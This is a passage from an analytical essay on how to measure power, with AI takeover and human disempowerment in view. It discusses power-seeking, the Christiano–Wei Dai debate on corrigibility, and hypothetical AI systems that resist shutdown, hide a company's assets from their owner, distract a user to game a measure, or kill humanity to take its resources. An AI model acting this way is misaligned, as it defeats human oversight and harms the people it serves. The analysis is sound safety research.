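With three outcomes, an agent's choice between the veto and the boost depends on how good the middle outcome is for it. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best 1 and the middle one m, the veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost is worth (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers the veto exactly when m is more than 1/3. If utilities are independent and spread evenly, two-thirds of agents prefer the veto. But if nine agents in ten like only one outcome and the rest have evenly spread utilities, about 93% choose the boost. If those nine instead dislike only one outcome, about 97% choose the veto. All three distributions can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so those conditions don't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

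### What the theorem rules out

Proposition 5 rules out a ranking that covers every pair of positions and guarantees, for every distribution Tarsney allows, that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position. It doesn't rule out complete numerical measures of power. Tarsney himself suggests one, which takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. Other measures can also score the veto and the boost:

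| Measure | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's average over sets of outcomes | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| POWER, with independent and evenly spread utilities | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Heitzig and Potham, in bits, if each single outcome is a goal | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Heitzig and Potham, in bits, if each pair of outcomes is also a goal | 1.91 | 1.58 |

These numbers are all correct, but we can't use them to predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Heitzig and Potham don't need their score to do this, because they designed it to guide an AI system that helps people. Their score switches from favoring the boost to favoring the veto when the possible goals include "a or b", which the veto can guarantee and the boost cannot.

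Predicting which position agents will choose is also a strange test for a measure of influence. The lotteries X and Y are fixed, so the agent has nothing to decide in either, and a measure of influence should score both at zero. Yet agents that want only one outcome tend to choose Y, and agents that dislike only one tend to choose X. These choices reflect what Barry would have called luck, so a measure of power can fail Tarsney's test without being a bad measure.

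Stronger assumptions about goals make more predictions possible. Gallow also treats desires as random, but he assumes that they are independent for different outcomes and symmetric around a common average. This makes easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents equally common. If they care only about a, b and c, at least half of them must choose the veto. Levinstein and Rushing define "goal agnostic power" as an agent's chance of getting what it wants when an observer doesn't know what that is. They conclude that this power depends on how likely the observer thinks each goal is.

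Under Gallow's assumptions, agents also tend to make choices that leave them more choices later. Having more choices later is not always power in any ordinary sense. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because so many possible plans begin with playing, an agent with random desires about how the whole game goes will probably play the first round.

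### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. One person's having it need not deprive anyone else of it, since several friends ordering pizza could each have it if the others would all defer. The menu of an agent with absolute power contains every possible lottery, so it includes every other menu, and no agent could do better in another position. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents therefore agree that no position is better, although an easy-to-please agent may find the veto just as good.

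Absolute power is probably unattainable, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. This menu contains the boost in its interior, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers it to the boost. An agent would prefer the veto only if it valued its middle outcome above 48/49, on a scale where its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. With independent and evenly spread utilities, about 98% of agents would choose near-absolute power. A population made up almost entirely of very easy-to-please agents could still choose the veto, but each would gain at most 0.01 by doing so.

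Whether an agent would fight for absolute power depends on the utility it already gets. Suppose a failed attempt brings the agent's worst outcome. An agent that has the veto and dislikes only one outcome already gets a utility of 1, so it has no reason to risk an attempt. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/2 from the veto, so it would try to seize absolute power if its chance of success were better than even. Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power, and so might not try at any odds.

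Tarsney expects the rankings to predict most about AI systems that have a good chance of achieving near-absolute power. He expects them to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for such power and pursuing power often means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he leaves open whether designers can reliably give these systems goals that make them avoid seeking power.

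## Whose values should define power

Predicting whether an agent will choose the veto or the boost in Tarsney's example requires knowing something about its goals. Given a utility function, the two positions are easy to compare, because each has a best achievable expected utility. But the ranking then depends on whose values the utility function represents, and someone else's values may reverse it.

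### Gains and ranges

The simplest value-relative measure is the gain an agent can secure. Take the best expected utility that any of its actions would give, and subtract the expected utility of a stated default:

gain = max E[U | action] − E[U | default].

U is the evaluator's utility function, and the evaluator need not be the agent. Subtracting the default removes what Barry called luck, but the result then depends heavily on the default. Suppose a resident of the envoy's country gives peace a utility of 100 and war 0. If a deputy would sign the treaty in the envoy's absence, the envoy's gain is 0. If a coin toss would decide instead, the gain is 50, and if war would certainly follow, the gain is 100.

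A score of 0 seems wrong for someone who can start a war. The range avoids this by comparing the best the agent can cause with the worst:

range = max E[U | action] − min E[U | action].

For this resident, the envoy's range is 100 whatever the default is. The mayor's range is 0, because this resident doesn't care what colour the town hall is. A second resident cares only about the colour, and gives blue 100, white 0, and yellow and green something in between. A third cares about both, and adds 95 for peace and up to 5 for the colour.

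| What the resident cares about | Mayor's range | Envoy's range |
|---|---|---|
| Only peace | 0 | 100 |
| Only the colour | 100 | 0 |
| Both, but mostly peace | 5 | 95 |

The unit of utility is arbitrary, but this matters little as long as there is only one evaluator. If the third resident multiplied all her numbers by ten, both ranges would grow tenfold, and the envoy would still have 19 times the mayor's power.

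The third resident could also say that the envoy holds 95% of the two officials' power and the mayor 5%. These shares add up to 100% only because her utilities for peace and colour add together. Suppose instead that a vault opens only if two guards turn their keys at the same time, and that opening it is worth 100. If both guards are going to turn their keys, each has a range of 100, since either could keep the vault shut. If neither is going to, each has a range of 0, since neither could open it alone. Xu's percentages of power work only if no such cases arise or there is a rule for dividing the credit.

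The range can also make people who can only destroy things look as powerful as people who can build them. A visitor who could burn down a library may have as large a range over it as the donor who decides whether to fund it. This makes the range useful for deciding whom to guard against, but the gain is a better measure for finding people who can help.

Oberman uses different measures for a person and for an AI system that advises her. The person's power is the value she can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. Suppose she chooses between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0, but follows advice without thinking a fifth of the time. The worst possible adviser would send her to the bad outcome every time she did, so she can guarantee only 0.8. Her power is still 0.8 if the adviser happens to be kind. Oberman takes this measure from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination,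 which holds that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person never takes advantage of them.

The value a person can guarantee under a single utility function can reflect luck as well as power. A patient who can only lie in bed can guarantee a value of 1 if lying in bed happens to be worth 1. Oberman therefore defines a person's power as the whole family of values they can guarantee, one for every possible utility function. The patient does very badly under any utility function that favours getting up.

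Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far it can shift the probabilities of events from what they would be if the person acted by default. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's values, so an ability to cause disasters counts as much as an ability to prevent them.

### Optimisation power in bits

The range needs a utility function in which the sizes of the gaps mean something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he counts the outcomes that an agent ranks at least as high as the one it got, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and turns the result into bits:

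optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, including the one achieved, are at least as good, so its optimisation power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would have given it 3 bits and the worst 0.

If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the fraction becomes the probability that, without the agent's efforts, the outcome would have been at least as good. Two bits then means that this probability was one in four.

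Yudkowsky intended his formula as a foundation for measuring intelligence. A commenter objected that it does not single out intelligence, because wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. That is an advantage for someone who wants to measure power. But the formula scores a result, and scoring only results confuses having power with exercising it, which Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. Measuring what an agent could do requires taking the highest expected score among all its possible actions.

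On that version, the resident who cares only about peace gives the envoy 1 bit and the mayor 0, since all four colours tie. The resident who cares only about colour, and has a strict order of preference, gives the mayor 2 bits and the envoy 0. The third resident ranks eight combinations of colour with peace or war, and prefers all four peaceful ones to all four with war. If the envoy brings peace and the colour is random, the four possible results score 3, 2, 1.42 and 1 bits, an average of 1.85. If the mayor paints the hall her favourite colour and a coin toss decides between peace and war, the two possible results score 3 and 0.68 bits, an average of 1.84. The officials score almost the same, although she would accept any colour to avoid a war, because a ranking doesn't include how strongly she prefers peace.

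*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that takes the sizes of the gaps into account. One candidate changes with the arbitrary unit of utility. Another depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The post ends without settling on one.

### Impact as a change in what one can get

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, explains why some events strike people as a big deal by proposing that an event has an impact on an agent to the extent that it changes how well the agent can get what it wants. For example, a traffic jam matters a great deal to commuters who are late and hardly at all to anyone else. Impact also depends on expectations. News that the sun won't explode would change the lives of people who had grown up expecting it to, but not the lives of people who had never expected it.

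This is different from how much the agent's plans change. When a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go, the driver's plans for the next hour change completely, but if every destination pays equally well, he can get what he wants just as easily. On the other hand, Turner imagines robots that value only pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian, they would lose everything they care about, while a human visitor would lose nothing.

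Some events affect nearly everyone in a given place, whatever their goals. If the sun exploded, it would ruin the plans of pebble collectors and commuters on Earth. Turner calls this kind of impact objective, although the explosion would not affect an alien on a distant planet.

What an agent can get depends partly on luck, so it is not quite the same as the agent's power. Suppose an unusually warm summer raises the value of a farmer's best possible harvest from 50 to 80. If the value of the harvest she would get by doing nothing also rises by 30, she is better off but controls no more than before, because her gain over that default is unchanged.

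### The argument that power depends on values

These measures all use somebody's values. The argument that every complete measure of power has to do so runs as follows:

1. To rank any two positions by power, a measure must weigh the differences between the outcomes available in each.
2. No way of weighing those differences is neutral between all sets of values.
3. A complete ranking by power is therefore relative to an evaluator.

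The first premise is false for some pairs, such as the mayor and the deputy who may use only two of the four colours. When a committee votes on a single proposal, every member can affect the same thing, whether it passes or fails, so the weight given to that difference doesn't change how the members compare. But Oberman mentions a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can travel freely. Each can do things that the other cannot, so an observer who wants to rank them has to weigh money against mobility. A defender of value-free power can consistently refuse to rank them, and Tarsney's result about complete rankings gives this position some support, but anyone who takes it must also give up most statements about what percentage of power humanity holds.

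The premise is consistent with Braham and Holler's view that a measure of an agent's power must leave out that agent's own preferences, because the measure can weigh outcomes by someone else's values.

The size of a physical change is a poor measure of how much an outcome matters, so it doesn't offer a way around the second premise. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world survives, when you don't know which way it is set. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, but by the second law of thermodynamics you must then release a bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat sent into space. The two bits are physically equal, but nobody cares about the photon. Similarly, shuffling stars that no one will ever see or reach would be a vast physical change with no importance to anyone on Earth.

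One might instead give every difference the same weight, as empowerment in effect does, though this is as much a choice as weighting them unequally. Oberman's measure for the adviser also treats all differences equally. Suppose that by default there is peace and the town hall is white. A mayor who can paint the town hall blue and an envoy who can start a war both get the maximum score, because each can raise the probability of some event from 0 to 1.

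A more promising reply is that money, energy and computing power are useful for pursuing nearly all values. People with different values could then agree that whoever has more of these resources has more power. Turner and colleagues similarly observe that someone who is tied up will find it harder to pursue most goals.

The reply works when one party has at least as much of every resource as the other. Otherwise, someone has to choose an exchange rate between resources. Suppose the first party has ten units of energy and two of living forest, and the second has four of energy and six of forest. A paperclip maker values forest only as fuel and counts each unit as a tenth of a unit of energy, so the first party's total is 10.2 and the second's is 4.6. A botanist counts each unit of forest as three units of energy, so the totals are 16 and 22. The paperclip maker and the botanist agree that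 more of either resource is better, but they disagree about which party has more power.

Wei Dai raised a worry of this kind in the discussion of Christiano's post. An unaligned AI might use up resources that are good for human goals to get resources that are good for its own. If an AI working for people copied this strategy, people might discover what they really wanted only after those resources were gone. Wei Dai then withdrew the point because Christiano's approach was temporary, and people would abandon it before using most of the universe's resources. The worry still applies to any scarce resource that could run out before then.

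Measuring power in money means using the exchange rates that markets have already set. Those prices depend on what buyers want and how much they can pay, so the evaluator adopts buyers' values, with rich buyers counting for more.

The second premise therefore seems right, though the disagreements it allows are often small. Two ordinary people will probably agree about which of two supermarket chains has more power, but they may disagree far more with a machine that needs no food or air. Lukes reached a similar conclusion about politics. This does not make power a matter of opinion, because once the third resident has stated her values, it is a fact that the envoy has 19 times the mayor's range.

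### Four possible evaluators

Power could be defined using at least four sets of values. The agent's own values are the natural choice for predicting what it will do, but an observer has to know what they are. Yudkowsky describes a coin that is tossed 30 times and lands in a random-looking sequence. If an observer may decide afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, the mind gets credit for 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky therefore requires guesses about a mind's preferences to help predict what happens next.

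The values of the people affected are a better guide to whom those people should fear or thank, but using them requires combining the values of people who disagree. An outside observer, such as a historian or a regulator, can apply one standard to every case, but it may be one that nobody involved accepts. The last possibility is to average over a distribution of values, as Turner's POWER does. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) proposes a similar method for committees, and averages over possible actions and voting procedures as well.

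### Gaining power by wanting less

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea that freedom is the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants, because people could then become free by getting rid of their wants. Measures of power that use the agent's own values face the same problem. Suppose a prisoner values a walk in town at 10 and a novel from the prison library at 1. She can have the novel but not the walk, so she controls 1/11, or about 9%, of what matters to her. If she stops caring about the walk, the figure rises to 100%, even though she still can't leave the prison.

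Her range does not rise, because the difference between taking the novel and leaving it is 1 both before and after. But first rescaling her utilities to run from 0 to 1 turns the range back into the misleading percentage. The unscaled range has the opposite fault, since it falls to 0 if she loses interest in the novel too. By that measure, a perfectly contented person would have no power because nothing she could do would matter to her.

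Dowding's definition of power, which Lukes and Haglund quote, has the same difficulty. He defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from this one only in other people's preferences. Because this keeps your own wants fixed, a man who wants only to watch television at home may score higher than a president who wants world peace. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to credit such a viewer with much optimisation power. He gets 10 bits for watching television if it is his favourite among 1,024 equally weighted ways to spend an evening, but only 1 bit if he had an even chance of watching it by default.

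An outside observer who values walks will think the prisoner equally powerless before and after she changes her mind. Heitzig and Potham will agree, because their measure covers any condition a person might want. One of their later axioms, in the 2026 version, directly rules out gaining power by giving up a goal one cannot reach. It requires that adding such a goal leave a person's power unchanged, so removing it cannot increase her power.

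### Manipulated wants

Other people can also change what someone wants. Suppose a factory closes a river to swimmers, then pays for a campaign that convinces the residents they never liked swimming. Judged by their present wants, they have lost nothing. This is Lukes's objection to taking wants at face value. Christiano describes a similar weakness in AI systems. If a system's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without harming him. An AI system rewarded for keeping people's measured power high could also change what they want.

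Oberman avoids this by judging everything by the values the person started with. Her loss of power is then what she could have attained alone minus what she gets. He leaves it to later work to handle changes in what people want. Keeping the original values fixed exposes the factory's campaign, but it can also count the results of learning as a loss of power. A smoker who reads about lung cancer might ask the local shop to stop selling him cigarettes. If the shopkeeper agrees, the smoker loses power as judged by his original values.

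The smoker and the swimmers differ in how their wants changed. Christiano is inclined to accept changes that come from kinds of argument and deliberation he endorses. But if a computer searched through every possible argument until it found one that could convince somebody to maximise the complexity of the universe, he would not conclude that it was probably fine for that person to do so. His distinction fits both cases, but it requires a standard for good deliberation.

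Manipulated beliefs cause a similar problem for measures of power. In the discussion under *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a commenter imagines an AI system that tries not to lower a driver's own estimate of what she can achieve. If she keeps thinking, she will realise that she is about to drive off a cliff and her estimate will fall, so the system distracts her. A measure has to use what she can really attain, given what she knows, rather than what she believes she can attain.

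Averaging over a fixed distribution of goals resists both kinds of manipulation. Swimming in the closed river counts as a lost option, whatever the residents now think of it. But the average also includes options nobody has ever wanted, such as filling the river with ball bearings.

### Killing all humans

The choice of values matters most in an example from *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, where the death of all humans might increase an AI system's power but would not increase humanity's. Suppose the system wants paperclips, controls 10% of the world's resources, and has a utility equal to the percentage it controls. If all humans die and it takes their resources, the best it can achieve rises from 10 to 100. The same event leaves no humans to make choices and removes most of what people wanted to choose.

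Killing everyone increases the AI system's power when measured by its own values, but uses up nearly all of its power when measured by human values. Before the killing, the system can either spare humanity or destroy it, and the difference between those outcomes covers nearly everything people care about, say 95 points out of 100. Afterwards, it might still decide whether wild animals survive, which could be worth 5 points.

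The claim that AI systems would go from 10% of the power to 100% is ambiguous. It might describe their share of resources, or how much they can achieve as measured by their own values. It might also describe their share of the influence that remains as measured by human values, in which case they would hold all of a much smaller total.

Measuring power with a distribution over values still leaves open whose values to use, because the result depends on which goals the distribution includes. If most of the goals concern arrangements of matter rather than people, human extinction affects measured power only through the options it opens or closes. If they are the goals of people now alive, extinction makes nearly all of them unreachable for the people who hold them. The values of the people affected seem the best choice for judging how bad an AI takeover would be, but they are a poor guide to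 whether an AI system would attempt one, because that depends on the system's own values.

### Present wishes and preferences on reflection

Even if we use people's own values, we still have to choose between what they want now and what they would want after more thought. Christiano and Wei Dai debated this while discussing corrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. Wei Dai saw a tension between respecting users' short-term wishes and staying competitive over the long term, because people make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues their real goals, especially if unaligned systems can exploit the errors.

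Christiano replied that by "short-term preferences" he meant the preferences people would have, on reflection, about the near future, such as staying in control or becoming better informed. The researcher Abram Demski wondered whether this would make an AI feed people junk food, which they enjoy now and avoid only for the sake of their later health. Christiano answered that people already take later consequences into account when they rank what happens soon.

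He brings in reflection because a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control. An AI should therefore aim to satisfy the judgment Paul would reach on reflection about whether he is in control, rather than "current-Paul's judgment". Suppose an AI system runs a man's company. Profits arrive every month, and the man says that he is in charge, but the system has moved the company's assets to a subsidiary he cannot control. If he understood the accounts, he would no longer say that he was in charge.

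Wei Dai pointed out that an AI may therefore resist being turned off if it decides, correctly or not, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Researchers had originally wanted corrigible systems so that someone could always turn the machine off with a physical button. Christiano accepted that people's reflective preferences might turn out to be against correction, but thought it might be worth making systems correctable in every case anyway, as a precaution.

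Another commenter, riceissa, observed that the point of reflection is to change people's minds, so an AI that follows their reflective preferences is likely to leave its present users unhappy. Christiano said he meant "actual preferences", the ones he would most want an AI to satisfy. He thought some idealised process of reflection was the best available way to find them, but that any particular process could fail. For example, his reflective self might be selfish and opposed to his current values. Wei Dai added that the AI would also have to learn how a person would reflect, and start from an accurate picture of the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and that this was where failure was most likely.

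When measuring power, it helps to separate whether a person's instructions work from which instructions she would give after more thought. The company owner's case shows that Christiano is right that her present opinion does not settle whether they work. But suppose an AI ignores the stop button because it correctly predicts that she would regret pressing it. She gets what she would have wanted even though the button does nothing, so in Barry's terms she has become lucky.

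Christiano could reply that she still has influence, because the AI would have stopped if her reflective preferences had been different. This is a real form of influence, close to what Napel and Widgrén measure, which is how sensitive an outcome is to a player's preferences. But she loses it when the AI is wrong about those preferences, which is when she most needs the button.

### Flexible influence as an average over future values

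Wei Dai also asked how an AI could gather influence for people who do not yet know what they want, and whether it would look for a strategy that is useful for a variety of long-term goals. Christiano answered that the AI would look for a strategy that is good for the user, and that even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than one that looked for such a broadly useful strategy. One natural approach is to "get into a good position to influence the world" and ask the user later.

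We can turn this into a measure. Suppose a person might, on reflection, come to have any of several utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If she will know which is hers before she has to act, the value of her position is

F = Σ pᵢ × max E[Uᵢ | strategy].

If she has to commit herself now, it is only

C = max Σ pᵢ × E[Uᵢ | strategy].

In F she picks the best strategy separately for each set of values, while in C she must use one strategy for all of them. F is never smaller than C, and the difference is the value to her of deciding later.

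Suppose a town inherits a valley. There is a 60% chance that after thinking it over the townspeople will want a forest there, and a 40% chance that they will want an observatory. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. If they commit now, they should plant the forest, which has an expected value of 60. If they wait until they know, they get 100. If rivals take a fifth of the valley in the meantime, waiting is still worth 80. Waiting is worse than committing now only if they would lose more than 40% of the valley.

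F has almost the same form as Turner's POWER, but its probabilities express the townspeople's uncertainty about their own values, whereas in POWER an analyst chooses them. Flexible influence therefore depends on the townspeople's values, even though it is not defined by a single goal. If they were certain that they would never want an observatory, the ability to build one would add nothing to F.

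The formula also needs a common scale for the different values they might come to hold. Suppose the right choice would be worth 1,000 instead of 100 if they turned out to want the observatory. Building the observatory now would have an expected value of 400. Waiting, with a fifth of the valley lost, would have 0.8 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 368, so they should no longer wait. Neither utility function determines whether 100 or 1,000 is the right number, which is the same difficulty that arises in comparing two people's utilities, even though only one town is involved.

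The probabilities must also describe the values the townspeople would reach by thinking well, which may differ from what they will probably want. If an advertiser has a 90% chance of persuading them to want a casino, the ability to build one should not make up most of their flexible influence. The townspeople also need to work out what they want before they must choose. If they have only an even chance of doing so, keeping the whole valley open is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, the same as if they were sure to find out but had lost a fifth of the land.

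## What it means for humans to lose power to AI systems

One party can gain an ability, such as power, without another losing it. By contrast, when rivals took a fifth of the town's valley, they gained exactly the land that the town lost. People who worry about AI often think of power as if it were land, which AI systems could gain only at humanity's expense.

### Whether one side's gain is another's loss

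Bales examines a simple argument that AI systems will disempower people. It says that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, so other parties, probably including humans, will lose it. The first premise is true of what he calls domination, which means having illegitimate power over someone, because domination requires a victim. But researchers expect AI systems to seek power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, because it helps with so many goals. One party can gain power-to without another losing it. A scientist who cures cancer and grows rich from it gains power-to, and so do the patients who recover. The argument's two premises use "power" in different senses, so its conclusion does not follow.

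In Tarsney's example of friends ordering a pizza, everyone has absolute power at once. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore get any possible pizza with certainty. If there are six friends, each has 100% control, for a total of 600%. A seventh, equally meek friend would also have absolute power, without reducing anyone else's.

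The example works because no two friends ever insist on different things. If one friend starts insisting on anchovies whatever the others want, she keeps control of the order and the other five lose theirs. If two insist on different pizzas, neither has absolute power any more. Tarsney therefore expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, though he leaves the exact conditions to later work.

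People and AI systems could end up deferring to each other. For example, a woman might follow every suggestion her AI assistant makes, while the assistant obeys every order she gives. Whichever of them speaks first can then bring about nearly any result in her affairs. It would be meaningless to say that she has kept 60% of the power and the assistant has 40%, but it would matter a great deal which of them might one day stop deferring.

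### When humanity's share of power has a meaning

Bales avoids calling power zero-sum, because that claim would require measuring gains and losses on a common scale and showing that they cancel out.

Suppose the island is divided into 100 equal plots. Whoever holds a plot controls everything on it and nothing elsewhere, and everyone agrees that all the plots matter equally. If humans hold 90 plots and AI systems hold 10, humanity has 90% of the power on the island. When an AI system seizes a plot from humans, humanity's share falls by one percentage point and the AI systems' share rises by one.

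Without these assumptions, the percentage means much less. If people disagree about how much each plot matters, they will calculate different shares. If a river runs through the plots, whoever holds the source can ruin the land downstream, so we can't tell who controls what by counting plots. And if 90 quarrelling families hold the human plots, "humanity" may be unable to do anything that needs 50 of them to cooperate, such as building a reservoir.

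For a fall in humanity's share to measure its loss, the total also has to stay the same. Suppose humans hold 90 of an island's 100 plots, and AI systems drain the surrounding sea to create 300 new plots for themselves. Humans still hold 90 plots, but their share has fallen from 90% to 22.5%. Someone who cares only about the old island has lost nothing, but someone who would have planted a forest on the new land has lost an opportunity if humans could have drained the sea themselves. So a fall in humanity's share may be a serious loss or no loss, depending on what people value and what they could otherwise have done.

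### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales thinks AI systems could disempower people in several ways, even though the simple argument fails. They could dominate people, take away their capacity to build a good life (which he calls incapacitation), or take over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement).

Domination requires only the ability to control people illegitimately, whether or not anyone uses it. If AI systems ran the main military and economic systems and could ignore human interests, they would probably dominate humans in this sense even if they never gave an order. Bales focuses on active domination, which also requires a motive. An AI system might control people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor.

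Both motives depend on how capable the system is. A weak system cannot control people, while a strong enough one can do their work better than they can and has little to fear from them. Active domination is therefore likely only in a "Goldilocks zone" between these levels of capability. If AI improves fairly continuously, some systems should pass through this zone. But Bales allows that the zone may not exist, because any system able to subdue humans might already have no use for them.

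Force would also have to serve an AI system better than trade. Countries often buy what others produce instead of invading them, because even the winner of a war may suffer heavy losses. If an AI system attacked people, they would retaliate, using the AI systems they still controlled and perhaps allying with others. The AI system might therefore prefer to hire people. Whether it would then dominate its workers depends on what makes power over someone legitimate. On one view, an employer's power is legitimate if the workers benefit. Bales favours the stricter view that the employer must exercise its power for their benefit. An AI system that hired people purely for its own ends would not meet this requirement, and presumably many human employers don't either.

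An AI system can incapacitate people without having power over them. If it covered farmland with solar panels, the farmers would go hungry even if it never gave them an instruction. The danger depends largely on how far the system's goals extend. Bales contrasts a program that advises, within the next minute, on a single share purchase with one that tries to make as much money as possible, by any means and without any time limit. The first needs few resources, while the second always has a use for more, including those that people need to live. It could take them even if people were neither useful nor a threat to it, so this danger remains after AI systems have passed through the Goldilocks zone.

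People can be disenfranchised and still live very well. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about human autonomy, or because humans have weapons that would make an attack not worthwhile. People could still run their own societies, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation did.

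How much power humans have lost in this scenario depends on what the evaluator values. Someone who gives 90 of 100 points to what happens on Earth will think humans still control most of what matters, while someone whose utility is proportional to the resources that go to good ends will think humans have lost almost everything. Bales leaves open whether the scenario should be called "disempowerment", partly because he is unsure whether morality demands ever more resources.

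His definition of disenfranchisement depends on how much influence humans have compared with AI systems, not on how humans share that influence among themselves. If one human dictator decided the whole course of civilisation, humans would still be shaping it, even though billions of people had no say.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than humans and pursue goals of unlimited scope, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He also mentions, but sets aside, the danger that many systems with modest goals might together deprive people of what they need.

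### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way humans could lose power to AI systems. This loss would not require any system to plot against anyone, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

The economy, the state and culture are large systems that shape the future and at present give people a fair amount of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue. Markets, for example, have no built-in ethical limits, and demand for human trafficking still sustains an industry.

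According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that taxes workers has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually run out of believers.

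AI could end this dependence. Firms that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to faster competitors, and states would fear falling behind their rivals. As AI systems took over the work, people's deliberate influence would weaken too, because strikes achieve little when employers can replace the strikers overnight, and so do boycotts by people who have no money to spend.

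In some places these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI could make that behaviour more effective. Websites have long tested variations of their content to see which hold people's attention, and the results can be addictive. An AI system could search for human weaknesses far more thoroughly.

People cannot count on one of these systems to fix problems in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This relieves poverty, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it, so the state has more economic power over them. The companies can also use some of their profits to lobby against the tax.

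Kulveit and colleagues expect that if all these systems drift away from human interests together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in their countries. They regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if people live comfortably, because people could no longer direct most of the economy's resources to their own ends.

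The argument depends on how far institutions serve people only because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. That is mildly encouraging for countries that will already be democracies when AI replaces their workers. But Norway is only a partial test of the claim, because it still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, police and army.

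David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, takes a darker view of democracy in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He argues that states gave people education and political power because this made their economies and armies more competitive. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and could protest all day, he thinks, governments would have to restrict protest to avoid collapse. Wiblin saw a tension, since people with so much free time, and AI systems to help them, would seem to have more political power than before. Duvenaud answered that this was why governments would crack down. Governments might also give the protesters what they wanted, but he doubts that they could, because he expects competition to force any party that wins office to adopt much the same policies.

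### Whether trade would protect people

Critics of the argument reply that people can become better off while their relative power declines. Retired people already live off savings and investments, and in future everyone might live off land, buildings and shares in AI companies. The law might also protect people from collectively stronger AI systems, just as it now protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of humanity combined. On this view, humanity's decline might resemble that of the European aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution while society as a whole grew richer.

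Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. The comparison may be too optimistic for humanity, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also human, had the same basic needs and could marry into their families.

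Trade also protects people less well once something they need becomes scarce. Suppose a family receives 100 a year from its shares, and spends 30 on land and energy and 70 on everything else. After decades of growth, its income is 500, and the goods that used to cost 70 cost only 7. But AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy thirtyfold, so what used to cost 30 now costs 900. The family can no longer afford the land and energy it used to buy, even though its income has grown fivefold.

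A family that owned its land outright would be much safer, because the same demand that prices out tenants would make it rich. The critics' reply therefore works best for people who own resources that will be scarce for AI systems, as long as the law keeps protecting their ownership. Duvenaud doubts that the law would protect it forever. He imagines a future government that considers it "criminally decadent" for a few humans to occupy an acre whose resources could support millions of virtual minds. But he admits that he has no decisive argument, and that people might go on collecting a small rent indefinitely.

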